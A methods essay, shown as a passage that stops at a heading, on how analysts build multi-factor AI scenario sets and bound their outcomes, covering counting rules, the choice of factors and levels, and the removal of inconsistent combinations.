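# How to bound the outcomes of AI scenarios built from many factors

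## What a multi-factor scenario set is, and three meanings of bounding it

A multi-factor scenario set is a group of descriptions of possible futures. To make one, an analyst lists the uncertain features of the future that seem to matter, gives each a few possible values, and combines the values. Analysts of artificial intelligence (AI) work this way because the things they want to know depend on several uncertain factors at once. For example, how much office work AI systems will do in 2030 depends on how fast the systems improve, how readily firms adopt them, and how governments respond to one another's progress. There are soon more combinations than a person could read, so the analyst has to bound the set. But "bounding" can mean several different things, and it is easy to do one of them and believe you have done another.

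### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is. A scenario describes something that might happen, and its writer need not believe it will. For example, "AI systems will do a quarter of office work in 2030" is a forecast, while "Suppose that AI systems improve quickly, but banks and ministries refuse to rely on them" begins a scenario. If AI systems turn out to do half of office work in 2030, the forecast was wrong, but the scenario wasn't, because its writer didn't predict anything.

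The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*, a review of how people build and use scenarios, treats the difference between scenarios and other statements about the future as one of degree. Predictions and forecasts carry the most confidence, projections carry less and may depend on stated assumptions, and scenarios carry the least. Scenarios also tend to describe many characteristics of the future together, leave out most of the detail, and come in groups, usually of two to seven. Because these are tendencies, some documents will be borderline cases.

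Writers on scenarios have complained for decades that nobody agrees what a scenario is. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, tested this by collecting 77 published definitions and counting the words in them. "Future" appeared 85 times, "possible" 26 times and "plausible" 19 times. They concluded that the field largely agrees that a scenario is a story about a possible and plausible future, shaped by outside forces, and that it belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. Neither "probable" nor "likely" was among the most frequent terms they listed. This is weaker evidence about the whole field than it seems, because their sources came mainly from the school of scenario planning that grew up around the oil company Shell, which emphasizes plausibility. Spaniol and Rowland mention another school that works from probable futures.

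### Where the method came from

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gave the word its present use after the Second World War. He took it from film and theatre, where a scenario is a sketch with just enough detail to convey the plot. As Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, recounts, Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union to show the US Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently, and he attached no probabilities to them. In the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn answers the charge that such stories lose touch with reality by pointing out that nobody is using them to predict. He recommends them for other purposes. They stop people from assuming that the year 2000 will resemble 1965, they force the analyst to deal with details that abstract argument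 lets one skip, and they serve as artificial case histories where real ones are scarce. (In France, Gaston Berger was developing a similar method at about the same time, as Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte (2017), in *Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research*, note, though his scenarios described futures that public policy should aim at.)

The table of factors comes instead from Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss-American astronomer who wanted to survey every possible solution to a problem before committing to any of them. Zwicky (1948), in *Halley lecture*, called this the morphological method and reported that engineers had applied it to jet engines during the war. Johansen, in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, lists the steps: state the problem, break it into parameters with a few values each, build a table of all combinations, remove those that contradict themselves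 or the facts, and choose among the rest. Planners later borrowed the table for scenarios. Futuribles' *Morphological Analysis*, a short guide for foresight practitioners, defines the plot of a scenario as essentially a combination of hypotheses about how the variables in a system may develop.

Scenario planners borrowed this method from engineering, where wrongly ruling out an option has different consequences. An engineer surveys the possible engines to pick the best one and build it, so ruling out a workable design by mistake means a missed opportunity. Planners can't pick the future, and they may have to live in one they ruled out by mistake.

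Shell turned scenarios into a business practice in the 1970s. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, attributes this to the growing unreliability of forecasts. Planning from them had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but from the early 1970s errors became more frequent and sometimes dramatic. Forecasters mostly assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so forecasts tend to fail just when a company needs them most, as Wack remarks in a passage quoted in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005). According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Wack focused on plausible stories about how the world around the company might develop. He thought scenarios that merely put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel, did not help people make decisions. An analyst who uses scenarios to get a numerical range for AI is therefore using them for a purpose that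 one of the founders of the practice did not much value.

### A set with two factors

Take a deliberately small example. An analyst wants to know what share of office working hours AI systems will carry out in 2030. Two things seem uncertain: how fast the systems' abilities grow, and how widely firms adopt them. Each of these is a factor, meaning an uncertain feature of the future that the analyst varies. Each factor has two levels, the values it may take. Capability growth is slow or fast, and adoption is limited or wide. One choice of level for every factor is a combination. Here there are only four, though the number climbs steeply as factors are added. (Other writers use other words for all this. Johansen's "parameter", "value" and "configuration" are factor, level and combination.)

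The share of office hours is the outcome quantity, which is what the analyst hopes to learn about and can measure. Suppose the analyst works out a value for each combination. The percentages below are illustrative and don't come from a forecast.

| | Limited adoption | Wide adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Slow capability growth | 10% | 25% |
| Fast capability growth | 20% | 60% |

A combination becomes a scenario when the analyst selects it, alone or together with similar ones, and writes it up as a possible future. The scenarios that one exercise publishes together are its scenario set. The envelope is the range from the lowest to the highest value of the outcome quantity across that set. If the analyst writes up all four combinations, the envelope runs from 10 to 60 per cent.

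Those two ends bound the set, but the real figure for 2030 could fall outside them, because "fast" growth could be faster than the analyst had in mind when writing down 60.

### Three jobs with one name

Much of the published method is about cutting the number of combinations. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, describes the aim as reducing the total problem space, which holds every combination, to a smaller one that is internally consistent. Johansen did this for Norwegian defence planners who wanted to know what security challenges their country might face. His group of experts chose four factors, which were the actor (four levels), its goal (four), its method (eight) and its means (six), giving 768 combinations. They then deleted every combination containing a pair of levels that could not go together, which left 12, a cut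 of more than 98 per cent.

Fixing the envelope means setting a lowest and a highest value for an outcome, which can be done without deleting any combinations. For example, someone might claim that AI systems will do between 10 and 60 per cent of office work in 2030. The Norwegian planners had no outcome quantity, so their twelve surviving combinations have no envelope in this sense.

Bounding can also mean limiting a probability, as in "the chance that AI systems do more than half of office work in 2030 is at most 30 per cent". An envelope of 10 to 60 does not limit that probability, because an outcome of 60 could be nearly certain or have a one-in-a-thousand chance.

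Suppose the analyst in the small example rules out the two mixed combinations as inconsistent, because firms will not hand work widely to systems that have barely improved, and firms facing competition will not ignore systems that have improved a great deal. This removes half the combinations, those with values of 25 and 20, but the envelope still runs from 10 to 60 because both values lay inside it. If the analyst had instead removed only fast growth with wide adoption, the count would have fallen by just a quarter, but the top of the envelope would have dropped from 60 to 25. The proportion of combinations deleted therefore doesn't show how far the range has narrowed, since the range narrows only when deletions reach its ends. The ends may often survive, because combinations in which every factor pushes the same way tend to read as coherent stories.

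Probability behaves more oddly. Say the analyst is willing to use numbers (many scenario writers are not), gives fast growth a 30 per cent chance and wide adoption a 50 per cent chance, and treats the two as independent. Before any deletion:

- fast growth with wide adoption has a chance of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15;
- slow growth with limited adoption has a chance of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35;
- the two mixed combinations share the remaining 0.50.

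If the analyst deletes the mixed combinations and shares their 0.50 probability among the remaining combinations in proportion to their probabilities, the chance of the 60 per cent outcome doubles from 0.15 to 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 0.30. The deletion halves the set and leaves the envelope unchanged, but makes the most extreme outcome more probable.

A bound can also limit an outcome's probability without removing any of the four combinations from the table. Fast growth together with wide adoption cannot be more likely than fast growth alone. So anyone who gives fast growth a chance of at most 30 per cent must also give the 60 per cent outcome, which requires both, a chance of at most 30 per cent, whatever they think about adoption.

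### Possible, plausible, probable

Whether an analyst may delete a combination depends on whether the test is possibility, plausibility or probability, which writers on scenarios do not always distinguish. A future is possible if nothing in logic or established fact rules it out. It is plausible if someone can give a chain of causes leading to it that an informed reader would accept. Its probability is a matter of degree and requires a number or at least a ranking. For example, fast growth with limited adoption looks possible. It becomes plausible once someone explains why firms would hold back, such as fear of lawsuits. Readers who all accept that explanation might still disagree about whether the probability is 5 or 40 per cent.

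Plausibility is an awkward bound because it depends on the audience as well as on the world. Kahn called it a great virtue in a scenario but warned against considering only plausible scenarios: "History is likely to write scenarios that most observers would find implausible". A set bounded by plausibility may therefore exclude what actually happens.

A scenario set that comes without probabilities has probably still relied on a few judgments of probability to decide what to leave out. Johansen holds that a scenario belongs in a set because it might happen, whatever its probability, yet his test of consistency also rejects combinations that rest on "highly improbable" assumptions. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program likewise expects any scenario in serious use to meet some minimal threshold of likelihood, but gives no figure for it.

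The only information a scenario set gives a forecaster is which outcomes it excludes. Suppose the analyst defines the levels so that they cover every case (growth below a certain rate counts as slow and everything else as fast, and the same for adoption) and then keeps all four combinations. The statement that one of the four will come about is then true whatever happens in 2030, so it gives nobody a reason to raise or lower an estimate.

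Shell's planners excluded a future by relying on a claim about the world that could have turned out false. By 1972, according to Johansen's summary of Wack, they had found that demand for oil was outrunning supply by so much that only ten years of low economic growth could have brought the two together, so they left a future of stable, low prices out of their scenarios. The Norwegian experts took a similar risk. They rejected every combination in which a state seizes control of the whole country, because they judged that only Russia might have a motive and that Russia lacked the capacity for the foreseeable future. This also eliminated every combination with regime change as its goal. They thus excluded the most severe cases in the table on the basis of one military judgement, and Johansen recommends testing how the result changes when such judgements change.

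A set that excludes nothing may still be useful. A defence ministry can test a planned force against it, and none of Kahn's reasons for writing scenarios requires it to rule anything out. But it does not narrow a forecast. An envelope does so only if its publishers are prepared to say that the actual outcome will fall inside it. Shell does not say this of its scenarios, which it describes as "absolutely not predictions or expectations".

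### The order of the work

For a large set, the analyst first chooses factors and levels and counts the combinations they produce. The analyst then removes combinations whose levels clash, and tests whether each remaining one would be kept stable by the factors' influence on one another and could be reached from the present. So far, only the number of scenarios is certain to have shrunk. The analyst next decides whether to attach probabilities. Those who do must set bounds on an outcome's probability when nobody knows how strongly the factors depend on one another. The analyst then picks a few scenarios to represent the rest. Guivarch and colleagues note that the right selection method depends on the intended use, since some methods favour diversity and others consistency. It makes sense to turn the set into a range for AI capability or impact only after these steps. Once the years in question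 have passed, the analyst can compare that range with what happened. In practice, analysts often return to earlier steps, and one who dislikes the final range may well change the choice of factors.

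## Choosing factors and levels, and counting the combinations

Each factor that an analyst adds to a table at least doubles the number of combinations, but the work of judging them grows much more slowly. Two formulas show why, and readers can also use them to check the figures in a published scenario set.

### The counting rules

Suppose there are J factors, and the first has K₁ levels, the next K₂, and so on. Any level of one factor can in principle go with any level of the others, so the number of combinations is the product

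N = K₁ × K₂ × … × K_J

*A Structured Method for Identifying and Visualizing Scenarios* (Seeve, 2018) includes an example for a Finnish company that sells electricity. The six factors are the focus of energy regulation, the electricity price, the kind of competitors, how often customers switch supplier, digitalization, and the Finnish economy. Regulation, price and competitors have four levels each and the rest have three, so there are N = 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

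Nobody wants to read 1,728 descriptions, so analysts usually judge pairs of levels instead. For example, can a high electricity price go with a deep recession? The two levels in a pair always come from different factors, because a factor has only one level at a time. To count the pairs, let L be the total number of levels in the table. L² counts every level matched with every level. Subtracting K² for each factor removes the matches inside that factor, and halving the remainder removes duplicates, since matching A with B is the same as matching B with A:

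P = ½ × (L² − (K₁² + K₂² + … + K_J²))

The electricity table has 21 levels, which makes ½ × (441 − 75) = 183 pairs.

The gap between the two numbers widens quickly. If every factor has four levels, they grow like this:

| Factors | Pairs to judge | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 160 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 448 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 720 | 1,048,576 |
| 14 | 1,456 | 268,435,456 |

The number of combinations grows exponentially, because each new four-level factor multiplies it by four. The number of pairs grows only quadratically, so doubling the number of factors roughly quadruples it. At one minute each, a group can judge all the pairs in a ten-factor table in twelve hours, but judging all the combinations would take about two years without a break. Ritchey says this difference is why judging pairs can reduce a large table at all.

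With ten factors of four levels, the people in the room supply only 720 judgements, but a computer still has to go through all the combinations. Each combination contains 45 pairs, so scoring every combination means handling 47,185,920 values. Seeve warns that a naive program could need hours or days for this, and offers a faster one.

### An example with 48 combinations

The office-work example had two factors with two levels each. A more realistic version could have five factors:

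| Factor | Levels | What decides the level |
|---|---|---|
| Capability growth | slows, continues, accelerates | how fast AI systems improve, compared with the last few years |
| Adoption | limited, wide | how many firms hand routine work to AI systems |
| Gap between open and closed models | wide, narrow | how far the best models that anyone can download trail the best ones that developers keep to themselves |
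| Safeguards | mostly fail, mostly hold | whether protections against misuse and loss of control work in practice |
| Binding international compute limit | no, yes | whether a treaty in force caps the computing power that developers may use for training |

The UK government chose similar factors for its own AI scenarios. There are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations and, by coincidence, ½ × (121 − 25) = 48 pairs, so judging pairs saves no work in a table this small. Adding one more factor with two levels would raise the number of combinations to 96 but the number of pairs to only 70.

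All this assumes that each factor keeps one level for the whole period, but adoption could easily be limited until 2028 and wide afterwards. If every factor can take a new level in each of five years, there are 48 combinations per year and 48⁵ = 254,803,968 paths. Treating each factor in each year as a separate factor gives 1,450 pairs to judge.

Some of those paths make little sense. If a compute limit stays in force once it has begun, it has six possible histories (it begins in one of the five years, or never) instead of 2⁵ = 32, and the number of paths falls to 47,775,744. It is simpler to define each level over the whole period, such as "wide adoption by 2030", which keeps the table at 48 combinations but leaves out the order of events. For example, a combination of wide adoption and failing safeguards doesn't show whether the safeguards failed before or after firms came to depend on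 the systems.

### A published table with fifteen million combinations

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) made a much larger table in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* to study how advanced AI could affect international security. Of its 14 factors, six concern the technology, including its capability, the speed of the transition to advanced AI, and the time until it arrives. Three concern competition and the main risks, and five concern control, including who builds the first advanced system and in which region.

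Four of the factors have four levels and ten have three, so there are 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 256 × 59,049 = 15,116,544 combinations, which matches the figure in the paper. The paper's text gives the total number of levels as 47, but these factors have 4 × 4 + 10 × 3 = 46, and the results table also lists 46. A 47th level would have raised the number of combinations by at least a quarter. With 46 levels, there are ½ × (2,116 − 154) = 981 pairs of levels from different factors.

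Kilian and colleagues asked survey respondents to rate each level individually for its likelihood and its impact on society and security, but not to judge those pairs. They received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact from academics, AI practitioners, and people who study risks from AI. They suspect that the impact questions put people off because they required more speculation. Respondents gave the highest impact rating, 0.88 on a scale up to 1, to a fast transition, in which a system goes from human level to far beyond it within days or less, but they rated its likelihood at only 0.45.

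Kilian and colleagues scored each pair of levels by averaging the two levels' likelihood ratings. Human-level general AI was rated 0.51 and a competitive transition 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53. This average does not measure whether the two levels are compatible. For example, low capability (0.27) and a fast transition (0.45) score 0.36 as a pair, but they cannot occur together, because low capability means that AI systems stay roughly as capable as those of 2022, which rules out a fast transition by definition. Even when two levels are compatible, the chance of both cannot exceed the chance of the less likely one, and the average is usually higher than that.

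The ratings are also not probabilities of mutually exclusive levels, because those could add up to at most 1, and the likelihoods of the four capability levels add up to 2.06. This is less surprising given that respondents were told to rate each level independently.

In the last step, Kilian and colleagues clustered the pairs using k-means, an algorithm that sorts items into a chosen number of groups with similar values, and developed four scenarios from the groups. They report using 1,120 pairs as input, which is more than the 981 that exist and more than the 1,081 that 47 levels would give even if levels of the same factor were paired. So the input must have included some pairs more than once or some levels paired with themselves.

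More importantly, the algorithm sorted pairs with similar average scores, not whole combinations of 14 levels. None of the 15,116,544 combinations received a score. The paper uses "scenario pairs" for both 15,116,544 and 1,120, so a reader could easily and mistakenly think that its method narrowed the first number to the second and then to four. The size of the table is therefore no evidence for the claim that the four scenarios "span the universe of plausible futures". They may still be worth reading as four different stories about AI.

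### Which factors to keep

Analysts usually begin with a long list of factors and shorten it (the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, went from 25 factors to nine). They usually keep the factors that are both uncertain and important to the outcome. They can include an important but nearly certain factor in every scenario as background, and drop an uncertain factor that would hardly affect the outcome.

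One way to rank factors is to have workshop participants vote. Seeve describes an exercise, proposed by Ogilvy and Schwartz, in which participants distribute poker chips among the factors according to how uncertain and relevant each one is. The two factors with the most chips become the axes of a table with four scenarios. This is quick, but it combines uncertainty and relevance into one number, so a factor that everybody considers decisive but fairly predictable can get more chips than one that is moderately important and very uncertain. The result may also fail to persuade the people who have to use it. Seeve cites researchers who followed professional futurists at work and found participants complaining that they couldn't see how the two axes had been chosen.

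An analyst who has even rough values for the outcome can measure how important each factor is. In the earlier two-factor example, AI systems did 10 per cent of office work under slow growth and limited adoption. Changing only growth to fast added 10 percentage points, changing only adoption to wide added 15, and changing both added 50. An analyst who tests the factors one at a time from that starting point will think both are fairly minor, and may drop the combination that sets the top of the envelope. So it is better to test each factor against several settings of the others.

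Some factors on a long list are causes or consequences of others. Investment in AI, for example, matters to office work largely because it speeds up capability growth. Listing both makes the table larger without adding many new futures. Graessler, writing about scenarios for strategy, includes the active and passive sum among the criteria for selecting factors. The active sum is a factor's total influence on the other factors, and the passive sum is their total influence on it.

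Suppose a group is considering job losses as a factor alongside growth and adoption, and scores each factor's influence on the others from 0 to 3. It scores growth's influence on job losses as 1 and adoption's as 3, and it thinks job losses influence neither. Job losses then have an active sum of 0 and a passive sum of 4, so they are a consequence, and the group could use them as an outcome quantity instead. But if the group believes large job losses would lead governments to restrict AI, the active sum is no longer zero and job losses may belong in the table.

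Graessler also selects factors by scope and time frame. A study of 2030 would therefore leave out factors that can't change much in so few years, such as the age structure of the workforce.

The compute limit in the 48-combination example partly fails the test for causes, because it would affect outcomes mainly by slowing capability growth. One reason to keep it is that governments can choose to impose it, so a reader may want to see what it changes. Keeping it adds some combinations that look doubtful from the start, such as accelerating capability under a binding limit.

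An analyst can also split a factor or merge two. The safeguards factor, for example, covers both misuse by people and loss of control over the systems. Splitting it in two doubles the table from 48 combinations to 96. If the two kinds of protection would nearly always hold or fail together, most of the extra combinations are wasted. But if one could fail while the other holds, the merged factor has no level for a future in which criminals misuse AI freely but the systems stay under control. Merging two factors therefore means assuming that they vary together, and that assumption is hard to see in the finished table.

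Seeve notes that many writers recommend using few factors because combinations multiply so fast, while others object that an early limit stops people from exploring. The counting rules support the objection up to a point. Ten factors with four levels each need 720 judgements, which a committed group can manage, and a computer can handle the roughly one million combinations. Twenty such factors would need 3,040 judgements, and few groups would think much about each one.

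### How many levels, and where to draw the lines

A factor's levels should be complete, so that every possible future falls under some level, and mutually exclusive, so that none falls under more than one. Weimer-Jehle (2023) discusses both properties in the textbook *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*.

Careful studies break these rules surprisingly often. In Seeve's electricity example, the share of customers who switch supplier in a year is low under 8 per cent, moderate from 9 to 14, and high over 15, so a share of exactly 8 or 15 per cent has no level. The price levels in the same table are low, moderate, high and "turbulent", where turbulent means that prices move between €0 and €200 per megawatt-hour. A year in which prices swing widely but average €40 would count as both turbulent and moderate, because "turbulent" describes how much the price varies, while the other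 levels describe how high it is.

Kilian and colleagues have one level for advanced AI arriving in under 20 years, which they define as before 2040, and another for 20 to 40 years, which they define as between 2035 and 2070. A system that arrives in 2037 belongs to both levels. Overlaps like this matter little in a story, but they make it impossible to give the levels probabilities that add up to 1.

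If no level of one factor is compatible with a particular level of another, Ritchey suggests adding a level such as "none of the above" or "not relevant" to the first factor. Otherwise the table would eliminate every combination containing that particular level, only because the first factor's list of levels was incomplete.

Two levels per factor keep the table small, but Seeve reports the criticism that using only extremes can polarize people's thinking. When a group disagrees about which levels to include, Ritchey recommends starting with the longer list of levels and settling the matter by judging which pairs are compatible. If two neighbouring levels get the same verdict against every level of every other factor, the analyst can merge them. If a level is so broad that it hides important differences in which other levels it is compatible with, the analyst should split it.

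This works well for deciding which combinations make sense, but finding the range of outcomes requires a second check. In the 48-combination example, a group might find that slowing and continuing capability growth are compatible with exactly the same levels of the other factors. Merging them would cut the table to 32 combinations. But AI systems would probably do less office work in 2030 if their progress slows than if it continues, and the bottom of the range could depend on that difference. Before merging two levels, the analyst should therefore also check that they lead to similar outcomes.

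### What goes wrong, and how to notice it

A factor that the analyst leaves out still has some level in the real future, so leaving it out fixes its level without recording it. If the example left out the compute limit, it would have 24 combinations, and most readers would assume that none of them included a limit. An envelope worked out from those 24 would hold only under that assumption.

The answer "it depends" is a useful sign of a missing factor. If a group is asked whether accelerating capability can occur with limited adoption, and someone replies that it depends on whether firms can be sued for an AI system's mistakes, the table may be missing liability law. Another check is to try to describe other people's scenarios, or surprising events from the past few years, using only the levels in the table. Anything those levels can't describe is a candidate for inclusion.

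Having many combinations does little to guard against a missing factor. Of the 14 factors that Kilian and colleagues use, the one called diffusion concerns who has access to advanced AI, and none concerns how widely firms use it. That is reasonable for a study of security risks, but someone studying office work could search all fifteen million combinations without finding the difference between limited and wide adoption. Weimer-Jehle lists the limited number of factors and the need to draw a boundary around the system as limitations of his own method. The checks above do not remove these limitations, because they can only find factors that somebody has thought of.

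Overlapping factors make a table look more thorough than it is. In the table by Kilian and colleagues, one level of the transition factor is a rapid but continuous transition that governments and companies pursue for competitive advantage, and one level of the race dynamics factor is an AI arms race. Both levels describe competition, so pairing them adds little, and pairing the competitive transition with international cooperation is close to a contradiction. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that their factors are not all mutually exclusive and that some respondents objected to this.

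A group tends to notice such overlaps when it starts judging pairs and finds itself rejecting some because of what the words mean rather than any facts about the world. Judging pairs also exposes loose wording, and Ritchey calls the procedure a "garbage detector" because the first attempt usually reveals concepts that are too vague, too detailed or too coarse and have to be reworked. Statistics are a weaker guide to overlap, because a high correlation may come from the way the scores were made. Kilian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between the scores of their two factors for risk, which overlap in meaning, but also one of 0.993 between the time until advanced AI arrives and the kind of actor that develops it, which are plainly different things.

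An overlap between factors can be worth keeping in a policy study. Ritchey describes a study of Sweden's bomb shelter programme in which one factor was where to put the shelters and another was the principle behind the policy. "Only the largest cities" contradicts "everyone gets the same shelter quality" by definition. Ritchey defends keeping both factors because one came from a study of costs and feasibility and the other from a government programme, and the contradiction showed officials that the two were in conflict. Even so, the extra combinations don't count as extra futures, and an analyst who gives each combination equal weight will count the shared feature twice.

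Extreme levels that are too mild do the most damage to a range. Deleting combinations can only narrow an envelope, so an outcome that the levels excluded will not appear at a later step. In the earlier office-work example, progress faster than the analyst's "fast" level could push the share above 60 per cent even if the analyst kept every combination. Adding factors would not necessarily help, because their extreme levels could also be too mild.

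Leaving the outer level open-ended only postpones the problem of levels that are too mild. "Accelerates" covers both growth slightly above the recent pace and growth at ten times that pace. But to work out an outcome, the analyst has to choose a number, and a cautious one will again be too mild. In Seeve's example, a high price is anything over €45 per megawatt-hour. A company that tests its plans at €50 has tested a high price by that definition, but has learned very little about what would happen at €150.

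Before showing experts the levels, the analyst can ask each one for a value they would be astonished to see exceeded, and compare the answers with the most extreme level in the table. The analyst can also set levels by the same method using only what people knew five years ago, and then check whether the present falls between the extremes. If it doesn't, the current levels are probably too narrow as well.

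## Removing combinations that do not fit together

A table of factors produces every combination of levels, including absurd ones. Analysts usually remove these with cross-consistency assessment, in which a group judges each pair of levels from different factors and rejects the pairs that can't occur together. A computer then deletes every combination that contains a rejected pair. Judging the pairs is harder than deleting the combinations, because people say "that can't happen" about self-contradictory futures, but also about ones they find hard to believe or would rather not spend time on.

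### Judging the pairs

Ritchey explains the procedure with a table made to help Sweden's rescue services assess how ready they were for accidents with hazardous materials. The facilitator takes two factors, such as the level of planning and the level of training, and asks whether either directly limits the other. If so, the group checks each pair of values from the two factors; if not, it skips them all. The group rejected the pairing of a full preparedness plan with only basic staff training because it judged that a rescue service could not have both.

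A group can mark a pair of levels as going together well, as possible but unlikely or far-fetched, or as impossible. Zwicky, who worked by hand, only distinguished possible from impossible. The middle mark is valuable in forecasting because it lets a group record a doubt without deleting anything. Kempf notes in a bachelor's thesis, *Visualizing General Morphological Analysis via Multidimensional Scaling* (2015), that software can switch the doubtful combinations on and off.

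Kempf also describes a program that scores each pair from −3 to 3 and ranks whole combinations by their average score. This gives more detail, but an average can hide a contradiction. A combination of five factors contains ten pairs. If nine pairs score 2 and the tenth scores −3, the average is still a fairly high 1.5, even though the tenth pair makes the combination impossible.

### Three grounds for rejecting a pair

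Ritchey sorts the reasons for rejecting a pair into logical, empirical and normative ones.

A pair of levels is excluded on logical grounds when their meanings contradict each other, as low capability and a fast transition do in the table by Kilian and colleagues. No future event can make such a pair possible, but Ritchey finds that contradictions usually account for only a small share of the rejected pairs.

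An empirical ground for rejecting a pair is a belief about how the world works. In a study of disaster planning in Kobe, Japan, the table included types of hazard and ways of reducing risk. The pair of earthquakes and prevention was rejected because nobody can prevent an earthquake yet, though new technology could make that possible. Ritchey also allows pairs to be rejected on empirical grounds when they are only highly improbable, so the reason for a rejection may be anything from a law of nature to a hunch.

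A normative ground is a view about what people ought to do. Fire chiefs working on the Swedish table rejected pairing expensive specialized equipment with poorly trained staff. They knew this was possible, and similar mismatches had caused problems before, but they considered it bad policy. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, warns analysts to use normative grounds with care and to label them clearly.

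It makes no sense to remove a combination from a forecast on normative grounds, because people may make bad choices. Even if a group thinks it would be reckless for firms to adopt AI widely while safeguards fail, it has to keep that combination. Normative grounds do make sense for someone designing a rescue service, who can choose not to buy the equipment.

### How much the method removes

Ritchey says that between 1 and 10 per cent of the combinations remain in most tables. The Norwegian defence table in Johansen is near the bottom of that range, with 12 of 768 combinations left after 176 judgements. According to Kempf, Russell Rhyne, who developed the method further after Zwicky, cut 189,000 combinations to fewer than 100.

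A few judgements can delete many combinations, so these figures don't reliably measure how much a group has learned about the future. Kempf's example is a table for planning a holiday, with 16,200 combinations and 397 pairs. Rejecting one pair, a day trip by plane, deletes 540 combinations. Rejecting 43 pairs leaves 4,641. If one of those 43 judgements is wrong, it may have deleted hundreds of combinations that the group never looked at.

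A wrong judgement can also remove a whole kind of future. In Johansen's Norwegian defence study, only one of the 12 surviving combinations involves large-scale military force. He grouped the 12 into six classes, and that combination alone formed the class called Strategic Attack. If the experts had rejected any of its six pairs, the study would have contained no large-scale attack.

Ritchey expects scenario tables about the distant future to keep a far larger share of their combinations than usual, because it is hard to confidently rule out what might happen decades ahead. So if an AI table for 2040 loses 99 per cent of its combinations, it is probably because its factors overlap or the group was overconfident.

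### Three exclusions in the 48-combination table

The example table from the previous section varies capability growth, adoption, the gap between open and closed models, safeguards, and a binding international compute limit. Suppose a group rejects three pairs, in this order:

| Rejected pair | Combinations it covers | Left after this step | Left at the end if the group restores only this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
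| Accelerating capability, binding compute limit | 8 | 40 | 30 |
| Accelerating capability, limited adoption | 8 | 36 | 30 |
| Narrow open-model gap, safeguards mostly hold | 12 | 27 | 36 |

The pair of acceleration and a compute limit leaves three factors free, so it covers 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The pair of acceleration and limited adoption also covers eight, but four of those include a compute limit and have already been removed. The figures in the third column therefore depend on the order in which the group considers the pairs. Those in the last column don't, so they are a better guide to how much each judgement matters.

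None of the three pairs is a contradiction. The argument for excluding acceleration under a compute limit is that developers need more and more computing power to improve their systems. But the Centre for Future Generations points out that capability doesn't directly follow computing power, partly because training methods also improve. A loose limit might hardly slow anyone down. The exclusion is therefore fairly firm if the treaty sets a tight limit but weak if it sets a loose one, and the level "yes" covers both.

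The argument against combining acceleration with limited adoption is that competition would push firms to use rapidly improving systems, but this assumes that firms can get them. The Centre for Future Generations' 2025 scenario set, *The future of AI*, includes an ending in which capability accelerates inside American and Chinese companies while the two governments keep the newest models off the market. Firms in that scenario can still use older models, so it isn't a pure case of limited adoption, but it shows how capability could accelerate without most firms being able to use the latest systems.

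A narrow gap may not fit with safeguards that hold, because anyone who downloads a powerful model can retrain it to remove its protections. In one of the Centre's endings, Decentralised Mayhem, a research collective does this and a wave of automated hacking follows. In another, A Bright Winter, open models are everywhere, but large organizations defend themselves with AI, suppliers of biological materials become more secure, and the worst never happens. AI progress has stalled in that ending, so the pair seems believable when models are fairly weak but much less so when they are powerful.

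If the group accepts this, it should reject the pair only when capability accelerates. This step then deletes one combination instead of nine, leaving 35 instead of 27.

Excluding combinations that pair a narrow gap with working safeguards is open to serious doubt, and it could lower the top of the envelope. It would remove the combination of accelerating capability, wide adoption, no compute limit, a narrow gap, and safeguards that mostly hold. AI systems might well do the most office work under that combination, because firms would have powerful systems, cheap versions to download, and few accidents to deter them.

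The other two exclusions probably don't change either end of the envelope, because they delete combinations in which one factor pushes towards more office work by AI and another pushes towards less. Ritchey observes the same pattern in tables whose levels run from low to high, with rejected pairs clustering where opposite extremes meet. The ends of the range in the two-factor example stayed the same for this reason.

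The three exclusions also change the proportions in the set. Capability accelerates in 16 of the original 48 combinations, but in only 3 of the remaining 27. Someone who used these counts as a rough guide to probability would conclude that acceleration had become much less likely, even though the group heard no argument against acceleration itself.

### Links that run through another factor

Suppose someone in the group also wants to reject a compute limit with wide adoption, arguing that a limit slows progress and firms won't adopt systems that have barely improved. This argument links the two factors indirectly, through capability growth. If both steps are right, the group should judge the limit against growth and growth against adoption, and those judgments will remove the combinations that don't fit. Rejecting the limit with wide adoption directly would cut the set from 27 to 21 and remove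 futures in which firms spread the systems they already have. Ritchey considers this a common beginner's mistake, so his facilitators keep asking whether the link between two factors is direct.

Checking only pairs can also miss real contradictions. In Kempf's holiday table, any two of ten days away, an all-inclusive hotel and a budget under €500 can go together, but all three can't. To catch such cases, Kempf first chose the trios of factors most likely to hide a conflict, which were six of the possible twenty, all involving cost. Kempf then checked 678 triples of levels from those trios and rejected 144. This removed more than half of the combinations that had passed the pairwise check, reducing them from 4,641 to 1,786.

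AI tables also have factors that depend on several others, although the holiday budget may exaggerate the problem because cost depends on nearly everything else in the table. For example, safeguards may cope with powerful models or with wide adoption, but not with both. Checking every triple is rarely worth the effort, and Kempf advises against it as a general rule. Rhyne preferred to read each combination that passed the pairwise check, which is practical for 27 combinations but not for 4,641.

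### The Centre's nine factors

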